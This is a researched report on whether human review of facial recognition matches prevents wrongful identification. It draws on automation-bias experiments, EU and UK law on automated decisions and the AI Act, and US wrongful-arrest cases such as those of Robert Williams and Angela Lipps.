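In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested the effect of a label on its own. They showed volunteers twelve difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw no label, while others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair. Those who saw labels were told that they came from a computer or from another person. The researchers assigned the labels without regard to the truth, so every pair appeared with both labels.

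| What the volunteers saw | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

When a pair of faces was wrongly labelled "same person", volunteers accepted the false match six percentage points more often, an increase of almost a third. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell faces apart, did not change significantly, but the label changed how much likeness they required before they answered "same". It could move someone from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that two pictures showed one person.

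In this experiment, labels from a computer and labels from a person had nearly the same effect, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted computers'. So a second reviewer who knows a colleague's decision may be swayed as much as one who knows the software's.

The effect can be larger when people have good reason to trust the machine. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) truthfully told 129 participants that a simulated system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Participants looked at a pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the system's answer and could change their own, but could not see the faces again.

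The system's advice raised overall accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. But on the pairs where the system was wrong, accuracy fell by a relative 31 per cent when people had ten seconds to look, and by about 45 per cent when they had two or five. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the system's correct one 1,513 times, and from a correct answer to its wrong one 138 times. Those 138 are the cases that human confirmation is supposed to catch. Participants were most likely to give way when they had been guessing, abandoning a third of their guesses on the pairs the system got wrong but only 7 per cent of the answers they had called definite.

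The size of this effect is uncertain, because the system made only six errors in the task. Other experiments had similar results. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that incorrect labels reduced accuracy. Hua and colleagues note that this happened even though participants were told to ignore the labels. In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, participants often failed to correct the system even when its only errors were on pairs that people normally found easy.

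People also reject correct answers from the machine. Participants in Hua's experiment must have done so often, because those with advice scored about 13 points below the system alone. Mueller and colleagues gave people the results of a system that made no mistakes on the test and told them that it had previously been over 99.9 per cent accurate. Everyone could have scored 100 per cent by copying it, but nobody did. A reviewer can thus accept some of a machine's errors while adding new ones. However, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found that even a less accurate person could improve on a machine if the two judged separately and their ratings were averaged.

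Reviewers' decisions also depend on how the system presents its result. Mueller and colleagues showed one group the system's similarity score and another only its verdict of "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match". Those who saw the score were more cautious when it was close to the threshold. On this evidence, showing reviewers a score is safer than showing them only a verdict. But because the system made no errors, the experiment didn't test how reviewers respond when images of two different people get a high score.

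In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), psychologists at Towson University showed 149 people a surveillance camera image of a real suspect and pictures of three lookalikes from the internet, all presumably innocent. They randomly assigned the lookalikes "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the face with the top score 4.2 on average for similarity to the suspect, compared with 3.6 for the middle score and 3.2 for the lowest. Almost three-quarters of participants named one of the three as the culprit, although they could have chosen "none of them".

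A second task replaced the scores with random biographical details. Participants most often picked whichever man had supposedly committed similar crimes before. This contextual bias is separate from automation bias, but police software can trigger both if it shows a criminal record beside a face and a score.

Professional fingerprint examiners are susceptible too. The Towson paper describes an experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of automated fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. In another study, examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier conclusions about the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Training evidently doesn't stop examiners' existing beliefs from influencing their comparisons.

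### Poor images and unfamiliar faces

Most of these experiments used clear photographs. Merino and colleagues asked 100 participants to compare sharp photographs with versions reduced to between 30 and 5 pixels from pupil to pupil, to find the point at which people can no longer compare faces reliably. For comparison, OSAC says recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes.

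Participants were right 50.7 per cent of the time at 10 pixels, which is no better than chance, and 35.9 per cent of the time at 5 pixels. Their confidence still averaged 77 per cent at 10 pixels and 70.7 per cent at 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor safeguard when the picture is bad.

Expertise helps only when the images are clear enough. Merino and colleagues describe a test by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images. They were between 94 and 99 per cent accurate with the best images, but between 45 and 54 per cent accurate with the worst. In another test, of 80 untrained people, those who saw the poorest video relied mainly on features outside the centre of the face. They found the inner features especially hard to make out on people with darker skin.

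In the Michigan case, for example, the analyst noted that the probe image was poor but still reported several features that it shared with the picture of Robert Williams. A blurred image can hide details that would rule someone out, leaving only a general resemblance.

The reviewer's ethnicity can also matter, because people are typically better at comparing faces from their own ethnic group, a pattern psychologists call the own-race effect. If the effect were strong in police work, reviewers might be worst at catching false matches among people from other ethnic groups, including groups for which some algorithms already produce more false matches.

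The evidence from these tests is mixed. Jeckeln and colleagues gave 105 people, about half Black and half White, a difficult test with equal numbers of Black and White faces. Both groups did poorly, with median accuracy between 56 and 64 per cent. The effect even seemed to reverse in the Australian passport experiment, where participants judged 52.3 per cent of non-Caucasian applicants correctly, compared with 48.1 per cent of Caucasian ones.

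White and colleagues think the gallery may explain this reversal. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more potential lookalikes for a Caucasian face. The researchers did not design the experiment to test this explanation and did not confirm it. But it fits the finding that when a gallery has more people from one group, searches for a member of that group return strangers who look more like the person searched for. A reviewer's own-race effect could therefore be large in a test with hand-picked pairs but disappear or reverse in a search of a particular database.

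### From the laboratory to a police caseload

Laboratory tests usually contain far more false matches than some reviewers see at work, and people appear to stop expecting mismatches when they rarely meet them. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when these made up half of the test, but nearly half of them when they made up only 10 per cent.

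False alerts were even rarer in live use in Western Australia and London, where an officer could go weeks without seeing one. In the Edakoth experiment, three-quarters of the pairs were false matches, so its catch rate of 79 to 91 per cent may overstate how often officers catch false alerts in live use. But an officer in the street can speak to the person and look at the face from several angles, which the volunteers with tablets could not do.

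A retrospective search has the opposite balance, because nearly every face on a candidate list belongs to someone other than the person sought. A reviewer who rejects most faces every day may get better at spotting false matches, or may start to overlook the rare true match. White and colleagues raise the second possibility for passport offices, where by one estimate about one application in 400 is fraudulent.

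Volunteers may also differ from the people who confirm matches for the police. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to catch more false matches than their volunteers did, and the passport results support this. But according to the Towson paper, many US agencies don't require people who use facial recognition to have training in comparing faces, and few users have it. Untrained volunteers may represent those users fairly well, but a test that allows 18 seconds for eight faces is weak evidence of how accurate an examiner could be when following all four steps of ACE-V.

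Volunteers also received only small payments and faced no consequences for mistakes. In real cases, knowing that a mistake could lead to an arrest may make a reviewer demand a closer likeness, while pressure to solve a serious crime may make the same reviewer accept a weaker one. These experiments can't show which pressure is stronger.

Researchers can't easily use police records to measure how often people catch false matches, because nobody knows the right answer to most real searches. A wrongly accepted match is discovered only if an alibi or other evidence exposes it, and a wrongly rejected one may never be discovered. White and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy at work by slipping lists with known answers into the ordinary caseload. For a police force, some of these lists would have to leave out the right person.

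## Which laws require a person to confirm a match before anyone acts on it?

The AI Act is the only general EU law that explicitly requires people to confirm a biometric match. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm the match, but it allows exemptions for the police and doesn't apply until December 2027. The EU laws already in force forbid certain decisions based on software alone, but mostly don't specify what a person must do with the software's result for the decision to count as human. The UK has a similar ban but no statute on facial recognition, although the government plans one.

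### Why lawmakers want a person to decide

The idea that a person should check a computer's result is older than police facial recognition. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. When the European Commission proposed a Europe-wide rule in 1992, it warned that a computer's result can look so objective that an official gives it too much weight and gives up responsibility for the decision. This is a fair description of automation bias, which Howard and colleagues measured nearly three decades later with their "same person" labels.

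Lawmakers and courts have since added other reasons for requiring a person to confirm a match. A person can consider information the software doesn't have, such as a prison record showing that the matched man was in custody on the day of the crime. Courts and employers can hold an official responsible for a bad decision. An official can also give reasons for the decision, which a suspect needs to challenge it. In a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, the EU Court of Justice observed that it may be impossible to find out why an opaque program flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

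These reasons require different kinds of review. A reviewer needs more information than the two pictures to weigh context. Holding someone responsible requires a record of who decided, and answering a challenge requires a record of why. Logging in and clicking "confirm" records only who decided. If an officer's only explanation is that the faces looked alike, the suspect has little more to dispute than a similarity score would provide.

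### The ban on solely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies, but not police forces when they investigate crime. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on biometric data used to identify someone, the exceptions apply only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require safeguards. These rules would apply to a shop that compares its customers with a gallery of suspected thieves, though the GDPR doesn't specify whether turning someone away at the door is a significant enough effect.

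Police forces come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 requires each member state to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. But a member state may authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. For biometric data, the directive requires "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights but doesn't list them.

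Article 11 therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at a match before the police act on it. Article 11 itself would let a national parliament authorise an arrest based only on the software's result, provided that the arrested person could then demand human intervention. Later review is much less useful for an arrest than for a refused loan, because the bank can still grant the loan, but the arrested person may already have spent a night in a cell.

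Neither law defines "solely". In guidelines on the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities say that Article 22 still applies to a decision when human involvement is only a token gesture, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. A clerk who forwards every match does not meet this standard. The guidelines don't specify how closely an officer with full authority must compare two faces.

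### When a score is already the decision

An organisation might try to avoid the ban by dividing the work, so that one body's computer produces a score and another body's staff act on it. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave only general information, arguing that the bank had made the decision.

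The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions against SCHUFA and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

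By the same reasoning, a face match could count as a decision if the officers who receive it nearly always act on it. The body that ran the search would then share legal responsibility for what followed, even if it arrested no one. This extension is plausible because the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive word their bans similarly, but it is not certain because the ruling interprets only the GDPR.

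It is also hard to say what drawing "strongly" on a match would mean. A bank that follows the score almost every time when lending probably isn't exercising much judgement of its own, but an officer who accepts almost every face match may only be doing so because the software is usually right. Almost all of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts were correct, so a careful officer and one who never looked at the pictures would both have accepted more than 99 per cent of them. To tell these officers apart, a court would need to know what they did with the few false alerts, or how they reached their conclusions.

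### What the passenger-data rulings add

Under EU law, airlines send booking details to a national passenger information unit, which automatically compares them with police databases and with preset criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. In a 2017 opinion on a planned agreement to share such data with Canada, the EU Court of Justice reasoned that automated analysis always has some margin of error, so a person must re-examine each positive result individually, "by non-automated means", before the authorities take a measure that adversely affects the passenger.

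The court applied the same rule in 2020 to the automated analysis of phone and internet records, in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group. The judges gave the later real-time collection of a person's data as an example of an adverse measure. So review must come before covert surveillance as well as before an arrest. This matters for face matches because police may watch a suspect for weeks before approaching them.

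The fullest account is in the 2022 ruling, which the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains had sought. The Court required several things of the human review:

- The unit must give its staff clear rules and objective criteria for reviewing results.
- Staff must check whether the passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was discriminatory.
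- The unit must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- If the review and the automated result disagree, the authorities that receive the information must give preference to the review.

According to figures before the Court, these reviewers rejected the automated system's results for at least five out of every six people it flagged in 2018 and 2019. That is good evidence that the review was not a formality and that the system was a poor guide on its own. The figure doesn't show how accurate the reviewers were, because it counts only the results they judged to be wrong.

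None of these cases involved facial recognition, but the argument about a margin of error applies to it just as well. The review requirement also has a stronger basis than Article 11 of the directive, because the Court derived it from the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A national law that let police act on a face match without prior review might satisfy the wording of Article 11 and still violate the Charter.

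The Court's objection to opaque programs is harder to apply to facial recognition algorithms. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human review. Developers also use machine learning to build these algorithms, but a fully trained one can apply the same settings to every search, so the ban need not cover it. Still, nobody can fully explain why such an algorithm gave two faces a high score. A reviewer can partly make up for this by comparing the pictures independently and recording which features agree. The rulings don't specify how many people must review a result, what training they need or how often they may be wrong.

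### Two people under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rule on confirmation covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may take an "action or decision" based on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

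The rule requires the company that supplies the system either to build in measures that ensure the double check or to specify measures for the user to put in place. The phrase "action or decision" is broader than the wording of the other European rules. It seems to cover a visit to a suspect's home or an entry on a list of suspects, even if neither has any legal effect.

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the double check by the serious consequences that an incorrect match can have for a person. The recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, also limits the burden of this check. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Such a log would show who confirmed the match but not why. The Act doesn't define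 "separately", so it is unclear whether the second person may see the first one's answer before looking at the faces.

The two-person rule has a large exception for systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. The Act doesn't define when a second reviewer would be disproportionate. A legislature could argue that a second check might delay everyone in a border queue, or that a search for a kidnapper is too urgent to wait for one. That argument would be harder to make for a search of old custody photographs that can wait until the next morning.

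If many countries use the exception, the two-person check will mainly bind private companies and public bodies outside these fields. Authorities that can detain or deport someone might need only one person to confirm a match before they act on it. An exempt police force would still have to assign oversight to someone competent and obey the bans on relying solely on the output.

The two-person rule does not cover one-to-one verification. The European Commission says that a system that only confirms a claimed identity is likely to have a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with one that may process the biometric data of many people without their involvement. Searching a large gallery also creates more chances for a false match, which supports the distinction. But some police work doesn't fit either category. Detectives who already have a suspect might use software to compare one custody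 photograph with one still from a security camera. The suspect hasn't claimed to be the person in the still, so this is not verification as the Act describes it, but the detectives haven't searched a database of many people either.

### Bans on relying solely on the output

Two other articles of the AI Act, which apply specifically to law enforcement, forbid any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is "based solely on the output" of the system. Article 5(3) covers live identification in public places, and Article 26(10) covers retrospective identification. Unlike Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, neither lets a member state make exceptions by law. But they cover fewer kinds of decision, because the directive also applies to those that significantly affect someone without having a legal effect. The AI Act's bans clearly cover an arrest, but may not cover a conversation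 in the street or a week of surveillance.

The bans have the same weakness as the older rules, because the AI Act doesn't specify what else must support a decision. An officer might look at the two faces, confirm the software's match and make an arrest. That decision could be read as not based solely on the software's output, because the officer also used their own judgement, or as based solely on it, because the officer had no evidence apart from the match.

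For live identification, the AI Act relies more on limiting the searches than on checking the results. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* bans live police use in public places except for three purposes:

- looking for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
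- finding suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, national law must permit the use, and the police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours. The preamble justifies restricting when the police may use live systems with a reason similar to the case for human confirmation. These systems have an immediate impact and leave "limited opportunities for further checks or corrections".

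The rules for retrospective searches are looser. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation when they are first trying to work out who a possible suspect is, provided that they rely on objective, verifiable facts with a direct link to the crime. The Cardiff search that led to Craig Walters would probably have qualified for this exemption, because the police had a picture from the victim's bus of an unknown man, but the ban on relying solely on the output would still have applied.

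Authorisation protects people from unjustified searches. A judge decides whether the police have good enough reason to run a search, usually before there is any result to examine, so approval does not show that the man on the candidate list is the man in the picture. The requirement in Article 26 to document each search in the police file could be more useful to someone the software has wrongly picked out, because a defence lawyer can ask for the record.

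*Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, warns the UK against copying the AI Act because the Act's safeguards are "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The criticism is reasonable for the two-person rule, since legislatures can exempt the police from it. It is less fair to the bans in Articles 5 and 26, which are vague about what a decision needs besides the system's output but don't allow any national law to authorise the police to act on that output alone.

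### What applies now

Most of the AI Act's rules on confirmation are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

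| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated decisions by police | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions by companies and most public bodies | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 5(3) | Police decisions based solely on live identification | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Confirmation by two people | 2 December 2027 |
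| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Police decisions based solely on retrospective identification | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the Act's prohibitions, a year and a half after the restrictions on live identification took effect.

The delay can be much longer for systems already on the market. The postponed rules will cover a system that went on sale before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The relevant date is when the supplier first sold that type and model, not when a police force installed it. If a model had been on sale since 2027, a force could therefore install it in 2029 and have no duty under Articles 14 and 26 for the first year or more of use.

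Until those dates, retrospective searches by police in the EU fall mainly under the Law Enforcement Directive, the Charter and national law. Exchanges between member states under Prüm II must also follow that regulation's specific rules. The gap is awkward because reviewers face long candidate lists in retrospective searches.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The AI Act does not apply to British police. Their rules on automated decisions are in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which Parliament amended through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the amended rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

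The 2025 Act relaxed the earlier restrictions for most kinds of data. The police may now make solely automated decisions with significant adverse effects if they inform the person, allow them to object and provide human intervention on request. This change doesn't apply to facial recognition, because it uses biometric data to identify people. To arrest someone based on a face match with no meaningful human involvement, the police would need either a law that required or authorised the decision or the person's explicit consent, which they are unlikely to get.

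Where a law does authorise such decisions, the police can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, so the person affected may not find out straight away. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and must be meaningfully involved in reconsidering it. Human review can therefore come after the decision, as it can under the EU directive.

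The Act gives little guidance on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. It requires decision-makers to consider, among other things, how far they relied on profiling, which means using data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. That may be useful for a program that predicts reoffending, but less so for a face search, which is meant to establish who someone is. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and could use them to set a demanding standard for face matches or to accept a very brief look.

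The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which the government first issued in 2013, states that facial recognition should always involve human intervention before anyone takes a decision that affects a person adversely. Police forces must have regard to the code, but breaching it is not in itself unlawful. The code does not explain what the intervention should consist of. The steps that officers follow, such as the repeated checks in South Wales and Gwent, come from the forces' own procedures.

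### Why a human check did not settle Bridges

In the leading British judgment on facial recognition, the Court of Appeal treated a human check as useful but insufficient. The court ruled in August 2020 in favour of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. He relied partly on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent testing, that its software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex.

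The lower court had given weight to the force's rule that officers approached someone only after a person had reviewed the software's match and agreed with it. The Court of Appeal accepted that this safeguard was important, including for data protection, but held that it did not satisfy the equality duty. The duty concerns the process a public body must follow, so the force had to investigate possible bias whatever happened to individual alerts. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying others, and that courts have long known that honest witnesses can pick out the wrong person.

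The National Physical Laboratory's later results suggest another reason. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of the Cognitec algorithm's false matches in every group at a threshold of 0.80, the error rate would fall from 5.5 to 1.1 per cent for Black people and from 0.04 to 0.008 per cent for White people. That would protect many people, but the ratio between the two rates would stay the same. To reduce it, reviewers would have to catch a larger share of the false matches that affect Black people than of those that affect White people, and nothing in the experiments on face matching suggests that police can count on that.

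*Bridges* requires the police to take reasonable steps to find out whether their software treats groups differently, but not to prove that it treats every group identically. The judgment leaves open how much difference between groups is acceptable, and how far good human review could justify using software with a known bias. The force also lost because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

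### The planned police law

The UK government intends to replace this mixture of general laws and local policies. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), its November response to a public consultation, the Home Office promises a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for organisations that use the technology, and a new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, the framework will be part of the Police Reform Bill.

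Evidence suggests that clearer rules would help. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a report in which the police inspectorate called the current laws fragmented and underdeveloped. British law enforcement bodies request over 300,000 retrospective searches a year, and some forces have no local policy for them. A face match does not meet the legal requirements for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

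It is not yet clear how the new law would treat human confirmation. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but wants to know before the bill reaches Parliament which safeguards would be in the law itself and which in a code of practice. The government also plans to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. An officer's acceptance of a match could therefore affect someone not suspected of a serious crime.

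The new law will also have to fit with the existing rules on automated decisions. The ICO insists in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that data protection law must remain central to governing these technologies. Otherwise, a statute that authorised face searches in broad terms might also give police the legal authority they currently need to take a solely automated decision. Parliament could prevent this by stating that permission to run a search does not allow police to act on the result without human review.

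*Response to the UK Government's consultation on new legal framework* (Gikay, 2026) recommends putting general principles and key safeguards in the statute and leaving detailed rules to regulations, codes and local policies. Under this approach, the statute could require a person to review every match before anyone acts on it, and a code could set out the training, records and number of reviewers for each kind of search. The government could then revise the code as the software changes. If the duty to review were only in the code, it might have no more force than the existing code, which the police can breach without breaking the law.

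## Is a second look at the faces enough, or must there be other evidence?

A second look is not enough when a resemblance is the only reason to suspect someone, because whoever looks again sees the same resemblance. In three of the best-documented wrongful arrests in the United States, at least one person compared the faces and accepted the match, but nobody checked where the suspect had been at the time of the crime.

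### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched for his face, and their analyst chose an outdated driving licence photo of Robert Williams from the candidate list. The state police told Detroit's detective that the result was only a lead, not probable cause, the level of suspicion that US police need for an arrest.

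The detective then put the old licence photograph in a photo line-up, a set of pictures showing one suspect and "fillers", people known to be innocent. He showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had not been there during the theft and had only watched the recording, so she was comparing Williams with the same footage that the software and the analyst had used. She picked him, and the detective obtained a warrant.

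Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters. According to a news report on techyes, he had been driving home from work when the theft took place, and he spent 30 hours in detention. Williams said the detectives saw the mistake after he held the still from the shop beside his face. The department later admitted to "sloppy investigative work".

By then the analyst, the detective and the contractor had all accepted the match, but none of them had added information beyond what was in the pictures, so their agreement was closer to one piece of evidence than three.

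### Angela Lipps in Fargo

In April and May 2025 a woman with forged identity documents committed bank fraud in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. A search with Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, pointed to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who had never been to North Dakota. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge compared the match with her driving licence photograph and her social media accounts. He had more pictures than many reviewers have, but they could not show him where Lipps had been.

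Lipps sued in September 2026. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Американка прекара 108 дни в затвора заради погрешно лицево разпознаване с AI* summarises her complaint, which alleges that the detective did not check financial and travel records that placed her in Tennessee or show the bank's tellers a line-up. The bank's cameras had recorded a woman with a different build and without Lipps's neck tattoo. The complaint also accuses the Fargo police of presenting the match as a positive identification without disclosing that nobody had independently confirmed it.

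Fargo's police and city government admitted at a press conference in March 2026 that the department had made mistakes. The police deny wrongdoing in the lawsuit, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, where she says nobody interviewed her, before officers took her to North Dakota to face eight felony charges. Her lawyer there asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, by which time she had lost her house, car and dog.

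Fargo's police chief replied that prosecutors had reviewed the case and found probable cause. But prosecutors depend on the file the police send them. If that file described an unconfirmed match as an identification, as the complaint alleges, their review could not have corrected the mistake.

The police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating the same woman and had the same lead, which the other department treated as proof. According to the complaint, West Fargo police declined to bring charges because nobody had confirmed the match, and one of their captains described facial recognition as something like a last resort.

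The accounts disagree about the probe image. Biometric Update describes a search with surveillance video, whereas the complaint describes one with the photograph on the forged identity card. The difference matters because the photograph on a forged card may not show the person carrying it. A reviewer could correctly match that photograph to someone who had never been in the bank, and only the camera footage would reveal the error.

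### Jalil Richardson in Jacksonville

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he met in a supermarket car park and then learned that it was stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that investigators ran footage from the car park through a search that returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". A detective could easily misread that similarity score as an 85 per cent chance that Richardson was the seller.

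The investigators showed a line-up to the buyer and his brother. This was a better test than the one in Detroit, since the buyer had met the seller face to face, but Argueta and colleagues still include Richardson's arrest among those in which a witness picked the wrong person. Reason found no sign that they took any other investigative step.

Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away. Time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville, so a call to his employer might have prevented the arrest. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Florida before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says that he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

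### How many cases there are

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, had counted at least 15 such arrests by the summer of 2026, all since 2019. Its count was 14 in April and seven in an earlier article by the ACLU lawyer Wessler. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* names ten states where police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested someone after relying on the technology.

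The true number is almost certainly higher, because a case becomes known only if the arrested person can prove their innocence, learns that police used facial recognition, and is willing to say so publicly. Police in much of the country have no duty to tell a defendant about the search, and a defendant who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never find out.

Some cases take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, over a bank fraud in Maryland in 2021, and the ACLU published her story in April 2026. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) recounts the case. Banks had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and sent back her name. A detective told the court that he had confirmed the identification by comparing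 the suspect's picture with an older photograph of Williams. She spent six months in jail in Maryland, where she had never been before.

The detective in that case did what a human confirmation rule would have required. But he relied on a stranger's search, and nothing in the account suggests that he knew which gallery the stranger had used, how long the candidate list was or how high her picture had scored. The same problem can arise when a business runs the search. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face.

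A count of 15 wrongful arrests can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches US police run or how many arrests follow. Wrongful arrests could be a very small share of the total. The cases are better evidence of how the mistakes happen, and they happened in very similar ways.

### Why the witness repeats the reviewer's mistake

When detectives find a suspect through a face search, a witness's choice of that suspect from a line-up is not independent support for the match, though detectives often treat it that way. It would be independent if they had found the suspect by a method unrelated to appearance. A face search selects people who look like the culprit, so if the suspect is innocent, the resemblance that led the software and the reviewer to the wrong person is likely to mislead the witness too.

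The usual way of choosing fillers makes this worse. As the ACLU argued in a lawsuit quoted by Reason, police pick fillers who look like the suspect, not the culprit. If the suspect is a lookalike, he closely resembles the culprit, while the fillers resemble the culprit only to the extent that they resemble the suspect. A witness who looks for the closest likeness will therefore tend to choose the suspect.

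The American Psychological Association's guidelines advise police to have evidence against a person before putting them in a line-up. This raises the question of whether a face match is enough evidence. Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the person the software had found. They say that in many known cases, the witness's choice seems to have been the only evidence besides the match.

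In one of the nine cases, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 for a carjacking. The search had returned an old booking photograph. The police put an old driving licence photograph in the line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim chose Woodruff's photograph. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, which the victim had not mentioned when describing the culprit. The police therefore had evidence other than her face that should have made them doubt both the match and the witness.

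### The Notre Dame line-up experiment

Argueta and colleagues tested how the size of the gallery affects a witness. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame and used police booking photographs of Black men, the largest group in their collection. Each student studied a photograph of one man, the "culprit", then sorted eight pictures into those that showed him and those that didn't. After a minute's break, the student saw six photographs one at a time and had to say whether any showed the culprit. Each student did this for six culprits.

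Some line-ups contained the culprit and five fillers. In the others, the researchers kept the same fillers but replaced the culprit with the innocent man whom a face recognition algorithm ranked as most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images.

| Who was in the line-up | Chose that person | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
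| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

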